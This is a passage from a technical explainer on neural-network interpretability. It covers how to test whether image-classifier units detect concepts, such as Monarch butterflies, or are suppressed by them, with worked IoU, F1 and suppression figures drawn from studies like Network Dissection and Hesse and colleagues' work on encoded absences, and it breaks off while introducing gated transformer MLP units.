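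Zhou and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports using the method to compare networks, but a score of 0.04 is still not strong evidence that a particular unit detects a concept. Unit 1199 has no grid, but one can count images instead of pixels. Its top 60 images give a score of 59/(60 + 1,241 − 59), or 0.048, which would pass the 0.04 cut-off.

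Gale and colleagues tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. In a VGG-16 network trained to recognise scenes, one of the two best-scoring units had an IoU of 0.15. It was active on 99% of the bus images and 49% of the others, and 53 of the 100 images that activated it most showed buses. In a version of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the best-scoring unit had an IoU of 0.11, and none of its top 100 images showed a bus.

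These counts may somewhat overstate false alarms, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a bus in a picture labelled "traffic light" counts as one. But background buses are unlikely to explain a top 100 with no images from the three bus classes.

### Does the score fall when the label is wrong?

If a description is correct, a worse one should score lower. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) used two checks to see whether measures meet this requirement. One randomly removed half of a concept's labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The other randomly added wrong labels until the concept appeared twice as often, which imitates a description that is too broad. A measure passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. The tests used units from vision and language models, as well as simulated units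 that matched a concept perfectly.

Their example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" fits every image that activates the unit, so its precision is perfect. "Dog" has perfect recall, because both dogs activate the unit. Only IoU singles out "pet", with a score of 1 against 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall", because they use the description to predict the activation. The names here follow Gale and colleagues.)

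Only five of the 18 measures passed both checks: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Precision and recall each failed one check. AUC and balanced accuracy, which is informedness on a different scale, also failed one in both versions tested. The difference between average activations also failed. CCMAS was not among the 18 measures, but it has the same weakness. Randomly removing half of the Monarch labels would lower unit 1199's CCMAS by less than 0.002.

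Most of the failures occur with rare concepts. When almost every image lacks the concept and leaves the unit inactive, these images dominate some of the scores, so a few hundred wrong labels barely change those scores. For concepts present in more than 10% of images, every measure except precision detected the extra labels.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested measures on units whose concept is known, mainly output units, to see which gave the correct description the highest score. Correlation did best, followed by cosine similarity, which is sensitive to a unit's average activation. For unit 1199, F1 is 0.09 at the top-60 threshold because of misses, and about 0.04 at the looser threshold, where recall is 0.90, because of false alarms.

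### What people see in synthesised images

Gale and colleagues also asked people to interpret synthetic images. For each unit, an image generator produced 100 images that strongly activated it, and the researchers arranged them in a panel. There were 3,299 panels: 256 for conv5, 2,048 for fc6 and 995 for the output layer. Five or six people looked at each panel, said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if they could.

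| | conv5 | fc6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Name matches the class of the most activating photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |

The last row covers only units with at least 80% "yes" answers. The names people gave to the output units, whose classes are known, were nearly always correct. For the few hidden units that people found easy to name, the most activating photograph often came from a different class. People saw dogs in the panel for unit 183 in conv5, and its most activating photograph was of a retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

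Participants had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfect detector for stripes would have counted as having no object. The low percentages for hidden layers therefore measure how many units detect objects, and some of the other 96% may detect other concepts, such as textures.

### Are there object detectors in hidden layers?

Gale and colleagues concluded that networks like AlexNet learn no object detectors in their hidden layers. Even the most selective units missed most images of their class, produced mostly false alarms, or both. The researchers accept that unit 1199 responds to something more common in images of Monarch butterflies than in other classes, and they mention a study in which removing selective units mainly harmed performance on the matching classes. They deny that this makes unit 1199 a butterfly detector.

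One objection to these tests is that they used the wrong concepts. The 1,000 classes are the network's final outputs, and a hidden unit may detect a part or texture that later layers use to identify a class. In Fong and Vedaldi's *Net2Vec* (2018), for example, unit 66 in AlexNet's conv5 seems to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Even if it detected torsos perfectly, it would produce many false alarms when tested as a sheep detector. Broden includes 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours so that units can be tested for such concepts. Zhou and colleagues had people check descriptions of the 256 units in conv5. Of the 194 descriptions that passed, 80 named something other than an object.

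This reply rebuts the claim that hidden units detect nothing, but it doesn't justify calling the unit a "Monarch detector". It also needs a limit on which descriptions count, since any unit detects "whatever activates it". If a researcher replaces "Monarch" with "orange and black pattern", the new description needs its own test, on images of other things with that pattern and of Monarchs whose wings are hidden. Nobody has shown that unit 1199 would pass such a test.

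Fong and Vedaldi found another reason to doubt single detectors when they compared the best single unit in a layer with a weighted combination of all its units for each Broden concept. In conv5, the combination did at least as well as the single unit for 76% of concepts at outlining the concept, and for 88% at detecting whether it was present. The single unit did better mostly for very small objects or concepts with few training images, where the combination could not be learned reliably. In the outlining task, performance stopped improving at about eight units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

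The best single unit for a concept often marked none of it in a picture that contained it. The overall IoU doesn't show these failures because it pools the pixels of all images. Many units were also the best for several concepts. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15% of units were each the best for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

Part of the disagreement comes from an older debate in neuroscience. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one thing, such as a person's grandmother. Researchers still dispute whether brains contain such cells and how to define them. Some would include a neuron that responds to several things, as long as it responds most strongly to one of them.

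Gale and colleagues use a strict test, in which every image of the class must activate the unit more than any other image does. A unit that passes has a recall of 1 at perfect precision. By this measure, the best hidden unit in AlexNet scored 0.08. Some of the same researchers had earlier studied small recurrent networks, which process items in sequence, and found units that met the same standard for single letters or words. These units appeared when the network had to remember a series of words, but not when it learned words one at a time.

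Gale and colleagues argue that a recurrent network holding several items in memory needs separate units to avoid confusing them, whereas an image classifier handles one image at a time. They acknowledge that the difference could also be due to size, since the recurrent networks were tiny.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for such units in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records of emergency patients and used diagnostic codes as concepts. For each code, they ranked the model's 2,304 units by how much information their activations carried about it. If p is the fraction of units that carry at least as much as the one in question, then

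surprisal = −log p

A unit's selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes. For example, one unit ranked fifth for congenital malformations, so its surprisal was −log(5/2,304) = 6.13. Dividing this by the unit's total surprisal gave a selectivity of 0.73, the highest in the study.

Knauer and Rodner tested the most promising unit for each of four prediction tasks. Two results were statistically significant after correction for the number of combinations searched. They conclude that a few units are moderately selective but none is a grandmother cell. Their measure is also relative, so a unit can rank first for a diagnosis even if no unit separates patients who have that diagnosis from patients who don't. The score therefore can't replace counting hits and false alarms, and it tends to be higher when researchers test fewer concepts.

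### Testing a label on new images

A label for a unit has to be tested on images other than the ones that suggested it. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived two descriptions of one unit in the image classifier ResNet-18 from the same strongly activating images. When they tested the descriptions, the unit's activation rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for the one about small round whiskers.

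Concept Induction applies this kind of test to a whole layer. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) trained the classifier InceptionV3 on ten kinds of scene and examined a layer of 64 units. For each unit, they separated the images that reached at least 80% of its maximum activation from those below 20%. A program searched for a logical description, built from the objects in the images, that fitted the first group but not the second. The description's score, called coverage, is the share of images in the two groups that it sorts correctly.

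The researchers then retrieved up to 100 new images per label from Google. They confirmed a unit's label if at least 80% of the label's images activated the unit, which was the case for 32 of the 64 units. For 29 of these, a statistical test on a further set of images showed that activations were significantly higher for the label's images than for images of other labels.

The 80% criterion is a test of recall with a very low threshold. The medians in the study's tables suggest that any activation above zero counts. At this threshold, many confirmed units also respond to images of other labels:

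| Label | Images of the label that activate the unit | Other images that activate it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 96% | 25% | 0.72 |
| Crosswalk | 81% | 23% | 0.58 |
| Skyscraper (unit 43) | 100% | 67% | 0.33 |
| Fence | 99% | 78% | 0.21 |
| Pole, handrail | 85% | 70% | 0.15 |

The last column gives the informedness at this threshold. Of the 32 confirmed units, 18 were active on more than half of the other images. Some of these would score better at a higher threshold. The skyscraper unit's median activation was 2.94 for skyscrapers and 0.81 for other images, so counting it only as on or off loses information. The unit for poles and handrails also passed the significance test, but passing shows only that activations tend to be higher for the concept.

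The number of confirmed units also changes between training runs. The group repeated the procedure with a retrained network for Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman's *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026), and found that 25 units met the 80% criterion, of which 24 were significant. The researchers call the differences slight, though the number of confirmed units fell by more than a fifth.

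Comparing images of a concept with random images is a weak test, because the unit may respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each image that strongly activates a unit with the most similar image that activates it less than average. If a unit's top images show cats in cartons, and images of cats alone activate it only weakly, it probably responds to the cartons. The paper uses this method to relabel a "spider" unit as a "spider web" unit.

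To do this automatically, they use a model that represents images and words as vectors. From the vector of each activating image, p, they remove part of what it shares with its look-alike, c:

v = p − γ (p · c) c

Both vectors have length 1, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much to remove. Suppose the first coordinate stands for cats and the second for cartons. With p = (0.8, 0.6), c = (1, 0) and γ = 1, the result is (0, 0.6), which keeps only the carton component. With γ = 0.5, the result is (0.4, 0.6).

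The subtraction can remove too much. One unit responded to elephants, and its look-alikes were other animals from the same habitat. With γ = 1, the method removed the animal content and assigned the label "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it assigned "African elephant".

To evaluate the labels, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each one and measured how strongly the images activated the unit. In ResNet-50, the average activation was 34% of the highest for any photograph in their test set, compared with 28% for SemanticLens, the method they extended. Averaged over four sets of units, the AUC for telling generated images from random photographs rose from 0.81 to 0.87, but the correlation with activations on real photographs barely changed, from 0.23 to 0.24. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums had a higher correlation, 0.28.

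Tests with generated images may also underestimate how strongly a unit responds to a concept. Sen Sarma and colleagues compared photographs with generated versions of the same scenes, using units whose confirmed labels matched an object in the scene. These units responded more strongly to the photograph in 66% of comparisons when the generator worked from text alone, and in 74% when it also used the photograph. A weak response to generated images is therefore a reason to repeat the test with photographs before rejecting a label.

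### When a unit earns the label

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a detector must be is partly a matter of convention. One standard they consider reasonable is stricter than a difference in average activation but looser than perfect separation. It requires some threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Precision and recall are then both above 0.5, so F1 is above 0.5 and IoU, counted in images, is above one third.

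This becomes a usable rule with three additions. First, the researcher fixes the concept and the threshold before looking at the test images, because the best of many combinations will look good partly by luck. Second, the test images include near misses, such as empty cartons and cats without cartons, and the unit responds to the concept in most images that contain it but not to the things that usually appear with it. Third, the researcher reports the image set and how common the concept is in it, since a unit can pass when half the images contain the concept and fail when one in 581 does.

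The same rule applies to parts, textures and colours, if someone can say which images contain them. Unit 1199 does not meet the rule for Monarchs at either threshold considered above. It misses 95% of Monarchs at the strict threshold and produces far more false alarms than hits at the loose one. Such a unit can accurately be called "selective for Monarchs".

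## Testing whether a unit is suppressed by a concept

A unit that goes quiet for Monarchs could tell later layers as much about butterflies as a unit that fires for them. Before calling it a negative detector, a researcher has to show that the concept itself pushes the activation down. Hesse and colleagues call this relation an encoded absence and define it by comparing two versions of the same image. A unit f encodes the absence of a concept if

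f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0)

Here C is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it does not, and x is the rest of the image, which stays the same. The definition applies to a unit, a concept and a context together, because the same concept may lower the unit's activation in one image and leave it unchanged in another.

Hesse and colleagues define a concept as any family of input patterns with a common effect on the unit. People add descriptive names such as "dog snout" afterwards. Hesse and colleagues also concede that the comparison can't be exact on photographs, because removing a snout means filling the gap with something else.

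### Two units built by hand

Suppose the previous layer has one unit that gives 1 when concept A is present and another that gives 1 when concept B is present. Both give 0 otherwise. A unit that computes "A and not B" needs a positive weight for A and a larger negative weight for B:

z = 2A − 3B

A unit that computes "not B" gets its positive part from the bias:

z = 2 − 3B

The table gives the pre-activation of each unit, followed by its activation after ReLU.

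| Image contains | "A and not B" | "Not B" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| A only | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| B only | −3 → 0 | −1 → 0 |
| A and B | −1 → 0 | −1 → 0 |

The "A and not B" unit does not fire when both concepts are missing, because nothing raises its pre-activation above zero. Its inactivity is therefore not evidence that B is present. The "not B" unit has a resting level of 2, so it can fire without any other concept. Unit B in the table of invented units combines the two designs.

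The context matters for the "A and not B" unit. Adding B to an image of A lowers the activation from 2 to 0, which satisfies the definition. Adding B to an image with neither concept lowers the pre-activation from 0 to −3, but the activation was already zero and stays there. A test for suppression should therefore either use pre-activations or start from images that activate the unit. (Activation functions that let negative values through allow other designs, in which the sign of the activation needs more care.)

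Maximising either unit's activation never produces an image of B. For "A and not B", the gradient of the pre-activation is +2 for A and −3 for B, so gradient ascent adds A to the image and removes B. For "not B", every image without B gives the same value of 2, so the result depends on the starting image and the regulariser. The photographs that activate these units most also lack B. Minimising the pre-activation reverses the signs, so B appears in the image for both units.

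Hesse and colleagues confirmed this on a two-output network that they built by hand, based on a model of motion vision in flies. One output subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion. The image patches that activated it most showed only left-to-right motion, and the patch that activated it least showed right-to-left motion, which suppresses it.

They then trained a small network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. The "no green pixel" output learned a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue pixels and a negative weight from the green channel, much like "A and not B". The "green pixel" output learned a negative weight from the red and blue channel, even though the number of red and blue pixels was unrelated to whether a green one was present. Training can therefore make a unit encode the absence of a concept even when this doesn't help with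 the task.

### From a suspicion to an intervention

The search for a suppressing concept starts at the bottom of the unit's range. A researcher looks for the input that minimises the pre-activation,

x̂ = argminₓ z(x)

either by synthesising an image or by searching photographs. Hesse and colleagues slid a window of 48 by 48 pixels across the ImageNet validation photographs in steps of 16 pixels and kept the eight patches with the lowest values for each unit. If most of them show spaniel faces, spaniels are a candidate for B.

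The next step is to compute attributions, which divide a unit's response to one image among the parts of the image. For a simple weighted sum, each input's share is its weight times its value. On an image of A alone, the "A and not B" unit gets +2 from A and −3 × 0 = 0 from B, so the attributions don't reveal that B suppresses the unit. On an image of B, B's share is −3. Similarly, attributions for the "Irish setter" output on photographs of setters cannot show the influence of spaniels, because there are no spaniels in them. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute attributions for the setter output on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. Regions with negative values show what may be suppressing the unit.

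Attributions are noisy, and a negative value does not prove that the region lowers the activation. Running every output on images of every other class also takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 classes, so Hesse and colleagues used only ten source images per unit, chosen because they contained the unit's least activating patches. The average negative attribution was 178 on these images and 112 on random ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but the random images also score high, and choosing images for their low responses makes large negative attributions more likely.

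Finally, the researcher inserts the suspected concept into images that strongly activate the unit and checks whether the activation falls. Of the three steps, only this one changes the input and so tests for a cause. It needs a control, because any pasted patch hides part of the photograph and adds artificial edges. The usual control is a random patch of the same size in the same place.

### What the patches did

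Hesse and colleagues ran the insertion test on three networks trained on ImageNet: two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and computes a set of values, called a token, for each square. For every unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average response over all units and photographs. Some values are negative, so the responses are pre-activations.

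| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Random patches made little difference. The least activating patches lowered the response by a further 65% in VGG19 and 81% in ResNet-50. The effect was smaller in ViT-B/16, where the response was 0.06 below the random control. A percentage would be meaningless there because the starting value is already negative.

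Hesse and colleagues repeated the test in earlier parts of ResNet-50, whose layers form four groups:

| Group | None | Random | Least activating | Further drop | Share of the random value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 81% |

They conclude that suppression is strong in the first and last groups and weaker in between. They suggest that the absence of simple patterns is informative in early layers, that the middle layers mainly build features from what is present, and that the absence of those features becomes useful near the output. The conclusion depends on measuring the drop as a share, because in absolute terms the first group has the smallest drop of the four. Response scales differ between layers, so a fair comparison would divide each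 drop by the normal spread of the unit's responses. The measurements also leave out the skip connections, which carry values past each block of layers and add them back in afterwards.

### Inhibition or a low value in an average?

For the two convolutional networks, each response is an average over all positions in the unit's grid. A patch can lower this average in two ways. It may reduce the unit's response to the object elsewhere in the photograph, as one would expect if a setter patch suppressed a spaniel detector. Or it may produce a very low value at its own position and leave the rest of the grid unchanged.

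A few strongly negative positions can greatly lower a unit's average pre-activation even if the rest of the grid doesn't change. Suppose a grid has 49 positions, each with a pre-activation of 1, and a patch changes four of them to −10. The average falls from 1 to (45 − 40)/49 = 0.10. If the researcher applies ReLU before averaging, the four values become zero and the average is 45/49 = 0.92, so nearly all of the apparent suppression disappears.

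The results for different patch sizes are compatible with the explanation that a patch only adds its own values to the average, which would make its effect roughly proportional to its area. In VGG19, the least activating patches lowered the average by 0.70 more than random patches at 32 by 32 pixels, by 1.74 more at 48 by 48 and by 2.79 more at 64 by 64. These drops are in the ratio 1 : 2.5 : 4.0, close to the 1 : 2.25 : 4 ratio of the patch areas. The most activating patches raised the average by 0.55, 1.20 and 1.97, also roughly in proportion to area. But inhibition of other positions could also grow with patch size, so these results do not rule it out.

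The measure for ViT-B/16 is even more prone to this problem. Hesse and colleagues used the lowest value among all tokens because the token that summarises the whole image hardly reacted to small patches. A single very low value at the patch can therefore lower the minimum, whatever the values of the other tokens.

Appendix B.5 of the paper compares the patch method with more controlled changes to the input. In the green-pixel network, the output for "no green pixel" averaged 0.22 on the original images and −0.11 after the researchers added a green pixel. Pasting in a patch also gave −0.11. In a network for skin lesions, the output for "malignant" fell from −0.06 to −0.73 when they added a coloured patch as in the training data, and to −0.98 with the patch method. Both methods lowered the output in both networks, and by the same amount in the green-pixel network.

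This does not answer the objection about averages. The green-pixel network computes a value at each position from a single pixel and then averages those values. A green pixel therefore cannot affect the response to any other pixel, and all of the drop comes from its own low value. The skin-lesion figures do not separate the two effects either, and the appendix does not cover the ImageNet units.

Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect on predictions. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important unit in the last hidden layer and pasted that unit's eight least activating patches along the photograph's border. The predicted class changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch showing a spaniel also gives the network positive evidence for "spaniel". To control for this, the researchers prevented every unit from rising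 above its original activation, and the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. The remaining gap of 4.7 percentage points, much smaller than the original 76, is evidence that lower activations alone can change a prediction. The result doesn't show where in the grid the activations fell.

One could separate the two explanations by applying ReLU first and then averaging only over positions that the patch does not cover. In a late layer, a unit's activation at each position depends on a large part of the image, so a patch in the corner could still affect these positions. If their average fell well below the random control, the patch would have reduced the unit's response to something else in the photograph.

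### Images that excite and inhibit a unit at once

Hamblin and colleagues have a more basic objection to studying a unit's lowest values. ReLU turns both −3 and −300 into zero, so the difference between them does not affect later layers. There is no obvious reason for a network to learn negative weights just to make a low value lower. A negative weight matters only when something else is exciting the unit. In the example of "A and not B", removing the negative weight would raise the activation from 0 to 2 on an image with both concepts, but would leave it at 0 on an image of B alone.

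They therefore look for "maximally tense images", which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. For each value i in the preceding layer, they multiply the activation by the gradient of the unit's pre-activation, which gives a contribution Sᵢ. They then add up the positive and negative contributions separately:

E⁺ = Σ max(Sᵢ, 0)  E⁻ = Σ max(−Sᵢ, 0)

The difference E⁺ − E⁻ is approximately the pre-activation. An image with both A and B has E⁺ = 2 and E⁻ = 3, and an image with neither has 0 for each. The unit is silent for both images, but only the first is tense. The approximation works well between hidden layers of some networks but much less well across batch normalisation, a rescaling step that ResNet-50 uses throughout.

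Hamblin and colleagues applied the method to a curve unit in InceptionV1 that the Distill researchers had studied. They measured it at the central position of its grid, which avoids the problem with averages. In some tense images, a curve at the preferred angle excited the unit while a curve elsewhere in the image inhibited it. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place, and these images were harder to interpret. The first group suggests that, for this one unit, a curve in one place counteracts the response to a curve in another. This evidence comes from attributions, and nobody confirmed it by erasing the inhibiting curve.

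Tense images can also mislead. When a layer represents more concepts than it has units, an unrelated concept may accidentally excite a unit, and the network can learn negative weights to cancel that excitation. To test this, the researchers trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden units, each output received contributions only from its own number. With fewer hidden units, unrelated numbers both excited and inhibited an output. In the later layers of InceptionV1, the same few images had large contributions for many features. Some crops of dog faces, birds and emergency vehicles were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 features sampled.

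Inhibiting images are also hard to guess from exciting ones. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 people six image crops that strongly excited a feature (here, a combination of units). They then asked them to pick another exciting crop and the most inhibiting one from a set of nine. Participants found the exciting crop in early, middle and late layers. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting crop in the first layer, where it often has the same pattern with reversed colours, than in the middle and late layers. The test did not show people several inhibiting crops and ask what they had in common, so people may still be able to name what inhibits some late units.

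### Almost every unit passes

Hesse and colleagues also counted the units whose response differed significantly between the least activating patches and random patches. They found 512 of 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. They conclude that encoded absences are a systematic property of image classifiers.

The counts are less surprising given how the researchers chose the patches. If the photographs measure 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for these networks, each one contains 144 windows, or about 7 million in the whole validation set. The test compares the eight windows with the lowest responses to random patches. Any unit whose response varies from patch to patch is likely to show a difference, even if those eight have nothing in common. The paper gives no such count for an untrained network.

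Also, with 100 photographs per unit, even a small drop in response can be statistically significant. Suppose a patch lowers a unit's response by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across photographs. The standard error is 0.06/√100 = 0.006, so the drop is more than three standard errors from zero and would count as significant.

The definition is similarly weak as a label. It requires only that some concept lowers the activation by some amount in some context, and a concept can be any family of patterns. A unit with a single negative weight from an active unit will usually qualify. This breadth makes encoded absence useful for describing how networks compute, but a label that fits 99% of the units in a layer does not distinguish kinds of unit.

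To be informative, the label needs a named concept and an effect size, such as the share of the activation that the concept removes:

suppression = (a_control − a_concept) / a_control

Both values are average activations after ReLU, one with control patches and one with patches that show the concept. Suppose unit B averages 4.5 on setter photographs with random patches, 1.2 with spaniel heads and 4.1 with cat heads. Spaniel heads suppress it by 73% and cat heads by 9%, so it is reasonable to call it a negative detector for spaniels. If cats and cars also suppressed it by 70%, the label would be wrong, even though the effect of spaniels was just as strong. As with any other label, the test needs new photographs of spaniel heads. Researchers have not agreed on a minimum effect, so anyone who uses one has to choose it in advance and report it.

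### Border Collies and Leonbergers

Hesse and colleagues looked for units in ResNet-50 that supplied at least 5% of the total attribution for a class. For each unit, they compared the most activating patches from that class with the least activating patches from all classes. They report that units which respond to one class are often suppressed by closely related classes. For example, one unit responds to Border Collies, and its least activating patches show Leonbergers, another breed of dog. This suppression could help a network recognise a Border Collie with a partly hidden snout, as long as nothing in the picture looks like a Leonberger.

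The idea is plausible, since ruling out similar breeds helps most when the classes are hard to tell apart. The evidence is three illustrated units, and for each one the researchers chose three of the eight lowest-activation patches so that the pictures showed a single theme. For the two units where they show all eight patches, the patches contain several concepts.

They argue that such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance because ImageNet has so many classes, but they don't report how many units follow it. The argument is weaker for dogs, because about 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. If the eight lowest patches came from random classes, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed a dog and about a 6% chance that three or more did. Someone who looks through dozens of units should therefore expect to find a few with three or more. Dog faces also had large contributions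 for most of Hamblin and colleagues' features, which suggests that they may instead suppress a dog unit through interference between concepts. Counting the related and unrelated classes among the lowest patches of every unit would be a better test.

### A shortcut in images of skin lesions

Absences can also matter when correcting a network's mistakes. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, and a network may learn to use the patch as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this problem by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant ones.

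An existing remedy penalises the network during training if the patch has a large attribution for the correct output. Since only benign images have patches, this discourages the rule "patch, therefore benign". It does not address the rule "no patch, therefore malignant", under which the patch suppresses the malignant output. The researchers therefore added the attribution for the other output to the penalty:

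loss = classification loss + λ (|attribution for benign| + |attribution for malignant|)

Both attributions cover only the area of the patch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracies averaged over five training runs. In the middle column, only the malignant images have patches.

| Training | No patches | Patches reversed | Malignant images with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
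| No correction | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Presence only | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Presence and absence | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Much of the bias remained after the full correction: the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions in images without a patch, but only 43% in images with one. A network trained on images without any patches also scored 0.81 on images without patches, which Hesse and colleagues take as a sign that their method removed the bias. However, that comparison did not measure how the corrected network reacts to a patch.

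The correction still helped in less extreme conditions. When only half of the training images carried the bias, accuracy with reversed patches was 0.46 with the presence penalty and 0.64 with both penalties. For a vision transformer, the gain was smaller, from 0.56 to 0.60. The drop in the malignant output from −0.06 to −0.73 in appendix B.5 is more direct evidence that the patch suppresses that output. Accuracy alone does not prove this, because the patch could instead raise the benign output.

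### What can look like suppression

Some automatic descriptions of units contain the word NOT but don't claim that a concept suppresses the unit. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical formulas by searching for the combination of outlined concepts with the highest IoU. One unit in a scene classifier got the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Of the 88 units whose formulas they judged meaningful, 10 had formulas of the form "this AND NOT that".

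Suppose water covers 1,000 pixels, 300 of them blue, and a unit marks 400 pixels, all of them water that is not blue. The IoU is 400/1,000 = 0.40 for "water" and 400/700 = 0.57 for "water AND NOT blue", so the search adds "AND NOT blue". It would return the same formula whether blue suppresses the unit or the unit detects muddy green water and has no connection to blue.

As an intervention, Mu and Andreas recoloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole from green to blue, and several networks changed their prediction to "grotto". But this edit removes green as well as adding blue, and the prediction does not show how the unit responded. They warn against treating their explanations as causal proof.

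The method also misses many cases of suppression. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) explains that AND NOT removes only the pixels that carry both labels. If two concepts never share a pixel, "A AND NOT B" covers the same area as "A". The outlines of a setter and a spaniel seldom overlap, so a search over masks would rarely produce "setter AND NOT spaniel". The usual search also checks only the most promising formulas at each step. La Rosa and Gilpin found that when overlapping concepts were involved, 10 to 40% of its results were not the best available, so whether a formula contains a NOT may depend on the search as well as on the unit.

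Hesse and colleagues took photographs that activated a unit and pasted in patches showing concepts that followed a NOT in the unit's formula. The average response in VGG19 was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with these concepts, and in ResNet-50 it was 0.15 with both. These formulas therefore do not predict which patches will suppress a unit. They may still accurately describe where the unit is active, since "water AND NOT blue" does not describe the effect of a blue square in the corner of the picture.

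A unit may also be active where an image contains nothing of interest. In *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*, Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues (2024) describe a pattern of activity that marks uninformative parts of an image, such as backgrounds. Each network they studied, including transformers and modern convolutional networks, had a single such pattern, which involved few units and appeared abruptly at an intermediate depth. Pasting a spaniel over some grass would probably lower the activation of a unit in this pattern. A researcher who tested only spaniels might then call the unit a negative detector for spaniels, even though a car or a teapot in the same place should lower its activation just as much.

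Units that a concept suppresses are most often confused with units that merely do not respond to it. For example, a car unit and a unit that cats suppress both output zero for cats. The table lists the expected result in each case, if the patch does not cover the object that activates the unit.

| Relation to concept B | Pre-activation for B alone | After adding B to an activating image |
|---|---|---|
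| B suppresses the unit | below its value for neutral images | falls more than with other objects |
| The unit does not respond to B | close to its value for neutral images | same as with a random patch |
| The unit marks uninformative regions | low | falls about as much as with other objects |

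## Reading negative values in smooth and gated units

In a ReLU network, the sign of an activation needs little interpretation. A positive value means that the unit is on, and zero means that it is off. Most language models use other activation functions, which let some negative values through. Two common ones are GELU and Swish (also called SiLU):

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)  Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here z is the pre-activation, and Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An older function, tanh, maps every pre-activation to a value between −1 and 1.

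| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | Swish | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 | −0.995 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 | 0.995 |

As their input becomes more negative, GELU and Swish dip below zero and then return towards it, so a strongly inhibited unit can pass on a value closer to zero than a mildly inhibited one. If a concept pushes the pre-activation of a Swish unit from −1 to −3, the activation rises from −0.27 to −0.14. The unit then meets the definition of an encoded absence if one measures the pre-activation, but not if one measures the activation.

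The sign of a tanh unit's activation is a matter of convention. Reversing the signs of the unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights flips the sign of its activation on every input but leaves the network's output unchanged. An activation of −0.9 is therefore as strong a signal as 0.9 and does not mean the unit is "off".

### Two negative factors can give a positive output

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token. This vector is called the residual stream because each layer adds something to it and passes on the sum. Each layer includes a block of units called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In many recent models, including the Llama and OLMo families, these units are gated, which means each one computes two weighted sums of the same input x and multiplies them.

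output = Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

The first sum, w_gate · x, sets how far the gate is open. The second, w_in · x, is the linear input. The unit's activation is Swish(w_gate · x) times the linear input. The unit multiplies its output vector, w_out, by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The table shows the four sign combinations.

| Gate sum | Swish of gate sum | Linear input | Activation |
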